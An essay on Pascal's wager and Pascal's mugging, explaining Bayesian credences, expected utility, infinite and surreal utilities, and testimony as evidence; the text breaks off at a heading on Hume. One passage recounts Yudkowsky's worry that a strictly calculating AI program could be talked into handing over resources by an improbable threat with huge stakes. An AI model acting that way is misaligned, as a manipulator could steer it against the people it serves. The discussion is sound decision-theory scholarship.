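# How an ideal Bayesian agent should weigh an unlikely claim with enormous stakes

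## What problem do Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging pose for a perfect reasoner?

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in decision theory, a stranger asks for something small, such as a wallet, and claims without evidence that handing it over will bring an enormous reward, or that refusing will bring an enormous harm. The claim is almost certainly false. But under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent multiplies how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability, and the stranger can name an outcome so large that the product exceeds the value of the wallet. The puzzle is named after Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for belief in God in which the reward is infinite.

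A person who pays such a stranger may simply have reasoned badly. The case is harder when the agent cannot reason badly, and describing such an agent takes a few technical terms.

### The ideal Bayesian agent

A *credence* is the probability that an agent gives to a proposition. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. One is coherence, which requires that credences are never negative and that they add up to 1 across a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold. An incoherent agent can lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. They will pay up to $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and up to $30 for a ticket that returns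 $100 if it is false. If they buy both at those prices, they spend $105 to collect $100, because exactly one ticket pays out. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

The other norm concerns new evidence. An agent that learns something drops to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, and scales up the rest in proportion until they again add up to 1. For a single hypothesis the easiest way to do this is with odds, the credence in the hypothesis divided by the credence in its negation. Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives the rule in this form:

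posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The *prior* is the credence before the evidence arrives, and the *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a man has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides. He picks one at random, tosses it three times, and gets three heads. The prior odds that he picked the two-headed coin are 1 to 2. That coin was certain to give three heads, while a fair coin had a 1 in 8 chance, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives posterior odds of 8 to 2, or 4 to 1, so the credence that he picked the two-headed coin rises from 1/3 to 4/5.

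To choose between acts, an agent needs *utilities* as well as credences. Utilities are numbers that measure how good the agent considers each outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of 50 utils (units of utility) has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility will give up 2 utils to get it. Utility need not be proportional to money. A person who prefers $50 for certain to an even chance of $100 may still be maximising expected utility, if the second $50 is worth less to that person than the first.

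The rule of multiplying and adding has a well-known defence. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises the expectation of some utility function if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions. First, the agent can compare any two gambles. Second, its preferences never run in a circle. Third, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers. Fourth, if it ranks an outcome between a better one and a worse one, it finds some gamble on the better and worse outcomes exactly as good as the middle one.

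An *ideal Bayesian agent* has coherent credences, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. It also makes no logical errors and has unlimited computing power. Coherence already implies much of this, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and so gets a credence of 1, however long its proof. No human does this. In 1915, for example, Einstein rightly became more confident of general relativity when he worked out that it entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known of for at least fifty years. An ideal agent would already have known that the theory entailed the anomaly.

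Critics object that people have no obligation to follow norms they cannot meet. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people can have reason to strive for an ideal they will never reach. In Pascal's mugging, assuming an ideal agent serves the narrower purpose of ruling out easy explanations for handing over the wallet, such as muddled arithmetic or panic.

### Why the claim gets more than zero

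Many Bayesians accept Regularity, the norm that an agent should give every logically consistent proposition a credence greater than zero. They therefore think the agent should not give the stranger's claim a credence of exactly zero, although doing so would let it dismiss the claim however large the promised reward, since zero times any reward is zero.

The main reason not to give a possible claim zero probability is that no evidence could then change the agent's mind. Prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them, so an agent that begins by ruling out a two-headed coin will still rule it out after a thousand heads in a row. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised leaving a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise you would be unmoved by astronauts returning with samples of the cheese. He called this Cromwell's rule, after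 Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony published a betting argument for the same conclusion in 1955. An agent with zero credence in a possible event will pay $100 for a ticket that returns $100 only if the event does not happen, so it can lose its money but cannot make a profit.

Regularity has a serious counterexample. Suppose that an agent knows nothing about the bias of a coin and spreads its credence evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. Its credence that the bias lies in a given interval then equals the interval's length. Since a single point has zero length, the agent gives zero credence to the coin being exactly fair, yet its opinions seem coherent. Some defenders of Regularity answer that the credence should be an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but below every positive real number.

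Whatever the right answer is, the coin example does little to justify giving the mugger's claim zero credence. Zero does no harm in the coin case because the agent can still come to believe that the bias is close enough to 0.5 for any purpose. But an agent with zero credence in the stranger's magic, and in everything like it, would still not believe in it if he began lifting buildings in front of the agent. It seems better to give the claim some tiny positive credence. Regularity does not determine how tiny, and much of the later argument is about that.

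### From the wager to the mugging

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, states the wager as three premises: rationality requires assigning a positive probability to God's existence; betting on God yields infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility; and rationality requires choosing the act with the greatest expected utility. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the premises imply that a rational person bets on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2008) says that betting on God means believing, or at least taking steps to believe.

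Many objections to Pascal's wager target its infinite stakes, but the stakes in Pascal's mugging are finite. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, imagined a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The threat presupposes that our world is itself a simulation and that the stranger can contact whoever runs it.

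The number is in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976, in which each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 is a tower of three threes, 3 to the power 3³, or 3²⁷. That is 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes with 7,625,597,484,987 layers.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 repeats the building of towers. Start with 3, build a tower of that many threes, use the result as the height of the next tower, and continue until the sequence has 3↑↑↑3 terms.

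The third of these numbers has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe (about 10⁸⁰), and the fourth is too large for any such comparison.

Yudkowsky argued that the improbability of the threat does not offset the size of its stakes. He agreed that the threat is very improbable, and more so than its few English words suggest, since a full description of the powers would be long. But if 3↑↑↑↑3 is multiplied by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, the result is still, for every purpose, 3↑↑↑↑3. The multiplication removes a few million digits from a number whose count of digits is itself too long to write down. A complexity prior, which gives complicated hypotheses lower probabilities, does not help either, because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to specify despite its size.

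Yudkowsky was concerned with how an artificial intelligence would respond to the mugging. A person would laugh at the threat and keep the five dollars, but a program that strictly calculated probabilities and utilities would have no separate standard for judging its answer ridiculous. If a philosopher tried the mugging on it as a joke, the program might conclude that the tiny chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths outweighed everything on Earth. Yudkowsky was sure that paying was wrong but could not say which part of the calculation was at fault, and he ended by putting the problem to any analytic philosophers among his readers.

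*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) changes the threat into a promise and presents the problem as a dialogue between a mugger and a fictional Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers to pay Pascal double the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines. The mugger raises the offer to ten times the value, then asks Pascal how likely he thinks the mugger is to keep his promise. Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value.

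Pascal has a good answer here, which is that his credence falls as the promised sum grows. His wallet holds 10 livres. He might give a 1 in 1,000 chance to receiving 100 livres tomorrow, but he gives a much lower chance to receiving 20,000, because he doubts the mugger has that much.

The mugger then offers utility instead of money. This Pascal cares about happy days of life and counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000. He also has *unbounded utility*, which means that every outcome has a finite value but, for any number, some outcome is worth more. The mugger now says that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal's credence that he has these powers is 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). His credence that the mugger has them and will also use them to keep whatever promise he makes tonight, however extravagant, is 1 in 10 quadrillion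 (10⁻¹⁶). Giving a single figure for every possible promise loses Pascal his wallet, because he can no longer reply, as he did to the offer of 20,000 livres, that a larger promise is less likely to be kept.

The rest is multiplication. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day, or 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the trade exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸):

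expected gain = 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 utils

Pascal says he has recently begun to doubt the mathematics of infinite value. The mugger correctly replies that his offer involves no infinite values, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Yudkowsky's stranger picks a number so large that no credence anyone would think of stating is small enough to offset it. Bostrom's mugger needs only a far smaller number, because Pascal has already disclosed his credence and the mugger chooses the number to fit it. If an agent's credence in a promise is *p* regardless of the promise's size, and the price is *c*, then the agent will pay for any promised reward greater than *c*/*p*.

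### Persuasion and manipulation

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend warns Pascal about a gang of muggers who ask for his utility function and his probability, then offer enough happy life to outweigh the loss of his wallet in expectation. Pascal expects some of tomorrow's muggers to look more honest than others, so his credence in them will vary, from perhaps 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁰. A mugger given the first credence offers something over 10¹² days, and a mugger given the second offers something over 10²⁰, so Pascal hands over his wallet in both cases, even though his credence is a hundred million times lower in the second.

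The mugging differs from ordinary persuasion because the size of the promised payoff, rather than evidence, moves Pascal. Evidence moves an agent when the agent observes something that would have been less likely if the claim were false, as with the three heads or the astronauts' cheese. Unlike an agent that responds only to evidence, Pascal acts the same whether or not the claim is likely. Whoever names the number controls what he does, and can easily name a larger one. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own resistance came from an instinct against "arguments 'anyone could make'", and Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, describes the mugger as "exploiting" Pascal's commitment to maximising expected utility.

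Small probabilities alone are not to blame. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares the mugging with a case he calls Moonshot. A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and she promises to release it in exchange for your pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Snow there is extremely unlikely, yet Kaczmarek would pay her. He would refuse a shifty man who promised to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, though he stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He explains that only the magic is outlandish. Another difference is that the chance of snow depends on the climate of southern California, and the warlord cannot improve her offer by talking. The contrast is imperfect because, as Kaczmarek grants, she too may be lying about the medicine.

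An ideal agent is in one respect harder to persuade than a human being. It already knows everything that follows from its own credences and utilities, so it learns nothing from the mugger's arithmetic, only that this man has made this claim. But if it shares Pascal's credences and utilities, it pays. It may not even feel cheated. When Russell's Pascal hears about the gang, he takes it as good news, because more muggers mean more expected utility. He is right by his own standards, and calling him exploitable doesn't yet identify a mistake, though it gives a strong reason to look for one. The exchange over the 20,000 livres may be a place to start, because there a bigger number made Pascal less inclined to pay.

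### Where the argument can be resisted

The mugger needs a probability, a utility and a rule that multiplies them, and philosophers have resisted him at each.

One way to resist the mugging is to deny that Pascal should have assigned the same probability to every promise, whatever its size. Coherence and Bayes' rule did not require him to, since they leave priors largely open. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while others add further requirements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute between them as unsettled. Perhaps the credence should shrink at least as fast as the promised reward grows, or perhaps the chance of the reward must be weighed against equally remote chances that favor refusing. Hiller and Hasan take the second approach in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, with a "many muggers" reply that they present as consistent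 with classical decision theory.

Pascal's utility function is open to challenge because Bostrom simply stipulates that it is unbounded. If it were capped at 10¹⁵ utils and his credence stayed at 10⁻¹⁶, the best possible promise would be worth a tenth of a util to him, less than the wallet. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational, though their reason is that such utilities allow gambles with infinite expected value. Others keep unbounded utilities and look for new ways to rank those gambles without giving them numerical expected values.

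An agent might instead accept the tiny probability and the enormous utility but deny that their product should decide what it does. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, finds maximising expected utility plausible in many ordinary cases but less plausible in Pascal's mugging. He relies instead on stochastic dominance, which favours one option over another only if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. But by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent that does not maximise the expectation of any utility function must violate at least one of their four conditions.

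## Does an infinite payoff settle the matter?

Pascal's wager involves none of the bargaining that Bostrom's mugger has to do, because an infinite reward is large enough to outweigh any finite cost at any ordinary credence above zero. The usual decision table for the wager has a column for each possible state of the world and a row for each action the agent might take, with f₁, f₂ and f₃ standing for finite utilities of any size.

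| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The symbol ∞ stands for a quantity above every real number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it two rules of arithmetic: ∞ plus any finite number is ∞, and ∞ times any positive number is ∞. For an agent whose credence in God's existence is *p*, the expected utilities are:

wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × f₁) = ∞

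wager against God: (*p* × f₂) + ((1 − *p*) × f₃) = a finite number

The multiplication rule makes the size of the credence irrelevant, and the addition rule does the same for finite losses. Suppose the agent gives God's existence the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger, 10⁻¹⁶, and a religious life would mean giving up a billion happy days. The agent would still have to wager, even if its credence were a trillion times smaller and it had to give up every finite thing it values.

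According to Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a finite reward could serve almost as well as an infinite one. Pascal addresses a finite number of people, so there is a smallest positive credence among them, and a large enough finite reward outweighs their costs even at that credence. This version stays within ordinary decision theory, but it is a mugging aimed at more people, since the size of the reward has to fit the credences of those it is meant to persuade. An infinite reward would work at any positive credence, but the agent's theory may not allow one.

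### Infinity against the axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions justify multiplying credences by utilities, and an infinite utility breaks at least two of them. One is continuity, the fourth condition. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that sets an agent's chance of winning salvation rather than nothing. If the agent prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, continuity requires some setting at which the gamble is exactly as good as the dollar. But if salvation has infinite utility, the gamble is better than the dollar at every setting above zero and worse at zero, so no setting makes them equal.

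*Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) describes two further failures that look worse. Suppose one coin toss gives salvation on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives salvation on heads and 10,000 utils on tails. Both have infinite expected utility, so the agent is indifferent between them, although the second is never worse and is better half the time. The agent is also indifferent between a 90 per cent chance of salvation and a 10 per cent chance, for the same reason.

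Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires continuity. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, describes a patient who will die within weeks without an operation but may die during it. The patient might prefer the operation at any chance of success, however small, because a long and happy life matters overwhelmingly more than a few weeks. That preference violates continuity, but Lehmann denies that it is plainly irrational, and he may well be right. It would be much harder to defend a patient who did not care whether the operation had a 90% or a 10% chance of success. Pascal's arithmetic makes the agent indifferent in the same way, and most of the wager's troubles come from this indifference.

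### Many gods

In 1746 Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well as Pascal did. If the argument works for the Catholic God, it works for any other source of infinite reward to which the agent gives some credence. The philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested that salvation might be found only in the church of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more candidates by describing, for each real number *x*, a god who would rather contemplate *x* than do anything else.

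The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* explains that a rival matters only if its reward is infinite, since Pascal's would otherwise trump it, and if the agent cannot pursue both rewards. If God saves everyone who accepts some common core of doctrine, his favourite number doesn't matter. Rivals can include things other than gods, such as a machine that gave infinite pleasure. Michael Martin's imagined "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't, would also count. An agent that follows Regularity has some credence in each of these.

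When two infinite rewards exclude each other, pursuing either has infinite expected utility, so the instruction to maximise expected utility cannot choose between them. If each god also inflicts infinite harm on the other's followers, the sum contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and the agent has no expected utilities to compare at all. (The many-muggers reply to Pascal's mugging sets finite claims against each other in a similar way.)

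Some defenders answer that the agent should still choose one of the gods, as a hungry ass between two bales of hay should eat from either rather than starve. This holds only if people who choose neither get no infinite reward, but the perverse master offers them one. Others argue that the rivals are less probable than Pascal's God, either because no tradition supports them or because an absolutely perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than a god with a favourite number. Even if they are, a lower credence makes no difference under Pascal's arithmetic, so this reply needs a new rule under which credence counts.

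### A coin toss over belief

Antony Duff in 1986 and Hájek in 2003 argued that the wager is invalid even if Pascal's God has no rivals. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of tossing is:

(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number) = ∞

Tossing the coin is therefore as good as wagering outright, and so is wagering only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies. Hájek's more damaging point is that almost anything one does amounts to a mixed strategy. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, as does someone who works hard to avoid belief. Multiplying either chance by ∞ gives ∞. Every act then has the same expected value, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another.

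Bradley Monton replied in 2011 that the coin toss only delays the wager. After tails, the agent is back where it started, with the same reason to toss again, and the probability that heads will come up eventually is 1. Robertson answered with a series of dice that have 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on, where the agent wagers only when a die lands on 1. The chance that it never wagers is:

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

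Kenny Easwaran and Monton then proved that the agent would wager with probability 1 if it made uncountably many rolls, which could in principle fit into any stretch of time. They grant that this is physically impossible but think people should do what an idealised version of themselves would end up doing. This defence seems weak, because unlimited computing power would not let an agent roll dice without limit, and the eventual result of repeated tosses does not show that any one toss is worse than wagering outright.

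Rejecting Pascal's premises does not avoid this problem either. If an agent thinks Pascal is almost certainly wrong but has a tiny positive credence that he described the decision correctly, that credence multiplied by ∞ is still ∞, so the agent must again assign every act infinite expected utility. An agent that follows Regularity and calculates with ∞ therefore has no more reason to step out of a fire than to stay in it. Hájek's objection to Pascal thus applies to nearly everyone, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Pascal's Revenge".

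### Zero and infinitesimal credences

A credence of zero would prevent all this, since 0 × ∞ = 0. The agent would then compare f₁ with f₃, and nothing in the wager implies that f₁ is greater. As with the mugger, the drawback is that no evidence can raise a prior of zero. The drawback is larger here because, to be safe, the agent would have to give zero credence to every possible source of infinite reward, including those nobody has yet described, and keep it at zero whatever it saw.

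An infinitesimal credence, which is greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number, seems to offer a compromise. Let ω be an infinite number that, unlike ∞, obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so that its reciprocal, 1/ω, is infinitesimal. An agent with a credence of 1/ω in a reward worth ω values the chance at ω × 1/ω = 1 util, so a loss of more than 1 util outweighs it. An agent might adopt such a credence because there may be infinitely many possible gods, with no evidence to favour any of them. Pascal ruled out infinitesimal credences by assuming that there were only finitely many chances of loss against the chance of gain.

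Whether the compromise works depends on the size of the infinity. According to Hájek and Jackson, Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal’s Wager?*, concludes that the wager succeeds more easily the larger the infinite utility is relative to the infinitesimal credence. For example, if the credence is 1/ω and the reward is ω², the chance is worth ω, and the agent would again give up everything finite for it.

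An infinitesimal prior also prevents learning almost as completely as a prior of zero, because infinitesimal odds multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still infinitesimal. A thousand heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, and even that factor would leave an infinitesimal prior below every positive real number. Only evidence with an infinite likelihood ratio could raise it above that level. Such evidence is conceivable. In a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, each ticket has an infinitesimal chance, yet someone who sees the draw can come to believe that a particular ticket won. But testimony, experiments and feats of strength normally have finite likelihood ratios, so an agent with an infinitesimal prior in magic would still not believe in it after watching the stranger lift buildings.

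### Ranking the infinities

The remaining option is to keep ordinary credences and infinite rewards but change how the agent compares bets. In 1994 George Schlesinger proposed that when expected utilities are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability". This rule addresses both the many-gods and coin-toss problems, because the agent should choose the more probable god and should wager outright rather than toss a coin. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule was ad hoc. Expected utility is based on conditions about rational preference, and Schlesinger's rule had no such basis.

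Bartha supplies the missing support by replacing utilities with *relative utilities*. These compare two outcomes, A and B, from the standpoint of a third, Z, which is no better than either. In ordinary cases the relative utility is a ratio:

U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) ÷ (u(B) − u(Z))

If A, B and Z have utilities of 60, 30 and 10, then A's utility relative to B, with Z as the baseline, is (60 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 2.5. Bartha can then define an infinite good without using an infinite number. A is infinitely good relative to B if the agent would give up B for any chance of A, however small, even if losing means getting Z. B's utility relative to A is then zero.

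Bartha's rule is to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome available. In the wager, salvation scores 1 and every earthly outcome scores 0, so wagering for God has an expected relative utility of *p*, and tossing a fair coin to decide has *p*/2. Bartha proves that relative utilities with these properties exist for any agent that meets the standard conditions other than continuity, so Schlesinger's rule now follows from a theory of preference. One drawback is that this scale gives every earthly life the same score, so the agent has to rank them in a separate comparison, using an earthly outcome as the measure.

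*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) keeps ordinary expected utility but replaces the real numbers with John Conway's surreal numbers, which include all the real numbers, infinite numbers such as ω, and infinitesimals such as 1/ω. ω/2 is less than ω, ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω − ω is 0. The coin toss with a consolation prize of 10,000 utils is worth ω/2 + 5,000, which is more than the ω/2 it is worth without the prize, as it should be. The paper also proves a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for surreal utilities. Continuity holds again because Hájek and Jackson's dial can now be set to infinitesimal probabilities. If salvation is worth ω and a dollar is worth 1, then a 1/ω chance of salvation is exactly as good as the dollar. The theory so far covers only decisions with finitely many possible states, which excludes the St. Petersburg game because it has infinitely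 many possible prizes.

The hyperreal numbers, from nonstandard analysis, include infinite numbers that behave the same way here. Lehmann uses them with a coarser comparison, counting a positive utility *x* as better than a positive utility *y* only if (*x* − *y*)/*x* is at least some positive real number. A finite consolation prize is an infinitesimal share of an infinite expectation, so his agent ignores it.

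Hájek objects that surreal and hyperreal versions of the wager misrepresent Pascal, who wrote that "unity added to infinity adds nothing to it" and regarded salvation as the best thing possible. If salvation is worth ω, then something worth ω + 1 would be better. Wenmackers replies that a larger number on the scale does not imply that any larger reward exists. For an ideal agent, what Pascal meant matters less than whether the agent has some credence in the larger reward, and an agent that follows Regularity presumably does.

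### Credences of 2 and 1 per cent

Suppose an agent has a credence of 2 per cent that infinite reward A is on offer and 1 per cent that an equally good reward, B, is on offer instead. It can seek only one of them. A life spent seeking either in vain is worth 90 utils, and an ordinary life is worth 100. The surreal expected value of seeking A is (0.02 × ω) + (0.98 × 90), or 0.02ω + 88.2. The agent can also toss a fair coin to decide between seeking A and living an ordinary life.

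| Act | Pascal's arithmetic | Schlesinger (chance of reward) | Bartha (relative to the best outcome) | Chen and Rubio (surreal utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek A | ∞ | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02ω + 88.2 |
| Seek B | ∞ | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01ω + 89.1 |
| Toss a coin between A and an ordinary life | ∞ | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01ω + 94.1 |
| Live an ordinary life | 100 | 0% | 0 | 100 |

Pascal's arithmetic gave a three-way tie, but every repair puts A first. Hyperreal utilities produce the same sums as the last column, with another infinite number in place of ω. The repairs differ on second place. Schlesinger's rule and Bartha's scale both rank seeking B equal to the coin toss. The surreal agent prefers the toss by 5 utils, because the two acts have the same chance of an infinite reward and finite goods can break the tie. Lehmann's agent is indifferent, because 5 utils are an infinitesimal share of the total.

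The order stays the same if each reward comes from a god who damns everyone who did not choose him. With damnation worth −ω, seeking A is worth 0.01ω, seeking B −0.01ω and an ordinary life −0.03ω, each plus a finite amount. Bartha would take damnation as the standpoint Z. From there, he suggests, every other outcome looks equally good, so each act's score is its chance of avoiding damnation, which is 0.99 for seeking A, 0.98 for seeking B and 0.97 for an ordinary life.

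The repairs do disagree about infinite rewards of different sizes. If B is worth ω² instead of ω, the surreal agent seeks B, because 0.01ω² is greater than 0.02ω. It would do so even if its credence in B were one in a trillion. Bartha would rather stay with A. He compares infinite goods to distant stars, which all seem equally remote from Earth however far apart they are. He thinks it imprudent to risk an infinite good for a better one when failure means an ordinary finite life. He calls this the Parallax Postulate and admits it is a matter of taste. Without it, his agent also seeks B.

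That choice matters because an agent without something like the postulate faces the mugging again, this time with larger infinities. In Chen and Rubio's three-god example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in Zeus and 0.1 in Apollo, who rewards only atheists. Apollo's infinite reward is larger, so the agent becomes an atheist. Anyone who can describe a still larger infinity, and get the agent to give it an ordinary positive credence, can change the agent's choice again.

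### What slight evidence can do

Chen and Rubio conclude that an agent facing the wager must still weigh the evidence. The wager was appealing because it implied that everyone with a positive credence should believe, whatever the evidence. But once infinite goods can be ranked, the agent has to ask how probable each one is. In their example, Theresa has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, who both offer an afterlife worth ω. She chooses Odin, and no amount of money from the Cult of Ra could convert her, even though each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. The same would be true if her credence in Odin exceeded her credence in Ra by only one part in a million. Money could convert her only if the difference were infinitesimal. A difference of 1/ω, for example, is worth one util, so she would convert for two.

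Evidence may easily redirect an agent that no finite reward could divert. Suppose the earlier agent, with credences of 2 per cent in reward A and 1 per cent in an equal reward B, learns something that is 2.1 times as probable if B is on offer as if A is. Its odds on A against B fall from 2:1 to 2:2.1. Before, it would have given up every finite good it had to keep seeking A, and now it would give them all up to switch to B. If A and B had been equally probable at the start, a likelihood ratio of 1.0001 would have been enough to decide between them. The evidence can be arbitrarily weak, provided that it changes which reward is more probable.

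The agent would also pay any finite price for evidence. Suppose someone sells a test that reveals whether A, B or neither is on offer. Without the test, the agent would seek A and have a 2 per cent chance of an infinite reward. The test raises that chance to 3 per cent, because the agent can seek whichever is real. This improvement is worth 0.01ω, which is more than any finite price. Even if the test had only one chance in a billion of working and otherwise reported nothing, it would be worth 10⁻¹¹ω, which is still more than any finite price.

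Bostrom's mugger would have little success with this agent if he kept to his original offer of a thousand quadrillion happy days. That offer can at most break a tie between acts that give exactly the same chance of an infinite good, and exact ties are probably rare. He would do better to say instead that handing over the wallet will bring Pascal closer to an infinite reward. If Pascal's credence in this claim exceeds, by any positive real number, his credence that paying would set him back, he must hand the wallet over. He would have to do the same with everything else he owned, so the decision depends on how far, and in which direction, a stranger's bare assertion should move his credences.

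## How much evidence is it that someone makes the claim?

When the mugger speaks, the agent learns only that a man has made a certain claim, and it updates on this as it would on any other evidence. If *t* is the probability that he would make the claim if it were true, and *f* the probability that he would make it if it were false, hearing the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by the likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*. Since *t* cannot exceed 1, this ratio is at most 1/*f*. If one person in a hundred would make the claim if it were false, hearing it from a person picked at random can multiply the odds by at most 100.

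In everyday life the limit is often very high. The forum post *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of someone who tells you they can juggle. People who can't juggle rarely say they can, so *f* is tiny and the remark is strong evidence.

Hardly anyone claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension either. Suppose one powerless stranger in a million would make the claim to get a wallet. The claim can then raise Pascal's odds by a factor of a million at most, so if his credence afterwards is 10⁻¹⁶, it was at least 10⁻²² before the man spoke. Even if only one of the world's eight billion people would make the claim falsely, the factor would be at most eight billion, so Pascal's final credence depends mostly on his prior.

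Hearing the claim may also lower the odds that it is true. A being who can grant a thousand quadrillion happy days has little use for ten livres, and may be less likely than a common thief to stop people in the street and ask for them. If one real Operator in a billion would do this, and one powerless stranger in a million, the likelihood ratio is 1/1,000. Pascal should then think the man is a thousand times less likely to be an Operator than before.

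### The newspaper and the ticket-holder

Testimony can easily overcome a prior of one in 10 million. Suppose a lottery sells 10 million tickets, one of which wins. A newspaper prints the winning number 99 per cent of the time and a random losing number otherwise. Today it prints 7,204,318.

If that ticket won, the chance of seeing its number in the paper was 0.99. If another ticket won, the paper had to make a mistake and then hit on this number out of 9,999,999 wrong ones, which has a chance of about one in a billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 990 million, and the posterior odds are:

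(0.99 × 9,999,999 ÷ 0.01) × (1 ÷ 9,999,999) = 99

A reader should give the report 99 to 1 odds of being correct, which is the paper's ordinary accuracy. The number of tickets doesn't affect these odds, because doubling it would halve both the prior probability that this ticket won and the chance that a misprint would name this ticket.

Suppose a man in a bar says his own ticket has won and asks for a loan until he can collect. Every winner would say this, and so would one loser in a hundred. The prior is the same as in the paper's case, and so is the 1 per cent error rate. But the likelihood ratio is only 100, so the posterior odds are 100 to 9,999,999, or about 1 in 100,000. The man's claim is weaker evidence because a loser who lies always names his own ticket, whereas the paper's errors are spread over all the tickets and rarely fall on any particular one.

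The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through similar cases in an 1814 essay, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*. A witness who deceives one time in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers. If he is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers when he deceives, the probability that 79 was really drawn is 9/10. If he has bet on 79 and would falsely name it in one of every nine deceptions, the probability drops to 9/120, or 7.5 per cent.

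Laplace then turned this result against Pascal's wager. Let the numbers in the urn stand for possible numbers of happy lives, up to some highest number *N*. A witness who wants followers does best to announce *N*, and Laplace supposed that he would do so in half his deceptions. If *q* is the prior probability that he deceives, the probability that his announcement is true is less than:

1 ÷ (1 + *Nq*/2)

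Multiplying this by *N* lives gives an expected reward below 2/*q*. For a witness who deceives one time in ten, the expected reward is fewer than 20 lives, whether *N* is a thousand or 3↑↑↑↑3. As *N* grows without limit, the probability becomes infinitely small. Laplace concluded that the infinity disappears from the product and that Pascal's argument therefore fails.

As an answer to the mugger, this relies on the urn, where every number is equally likely to come out. The prior for the highest number is therefore 1/*N*, which shrinks exactly as fast as the reward grows. The witness's greed explains why his testimony, unlike the newspaper's, cannot make up for that low prior, but it doesn't explain why the prior should be 1/*N*. Bostrom's Pascal gives every promise the same credence, so for him the product of credence and reward keeps growing with *N*.

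### Hume's miracles and Price's reply

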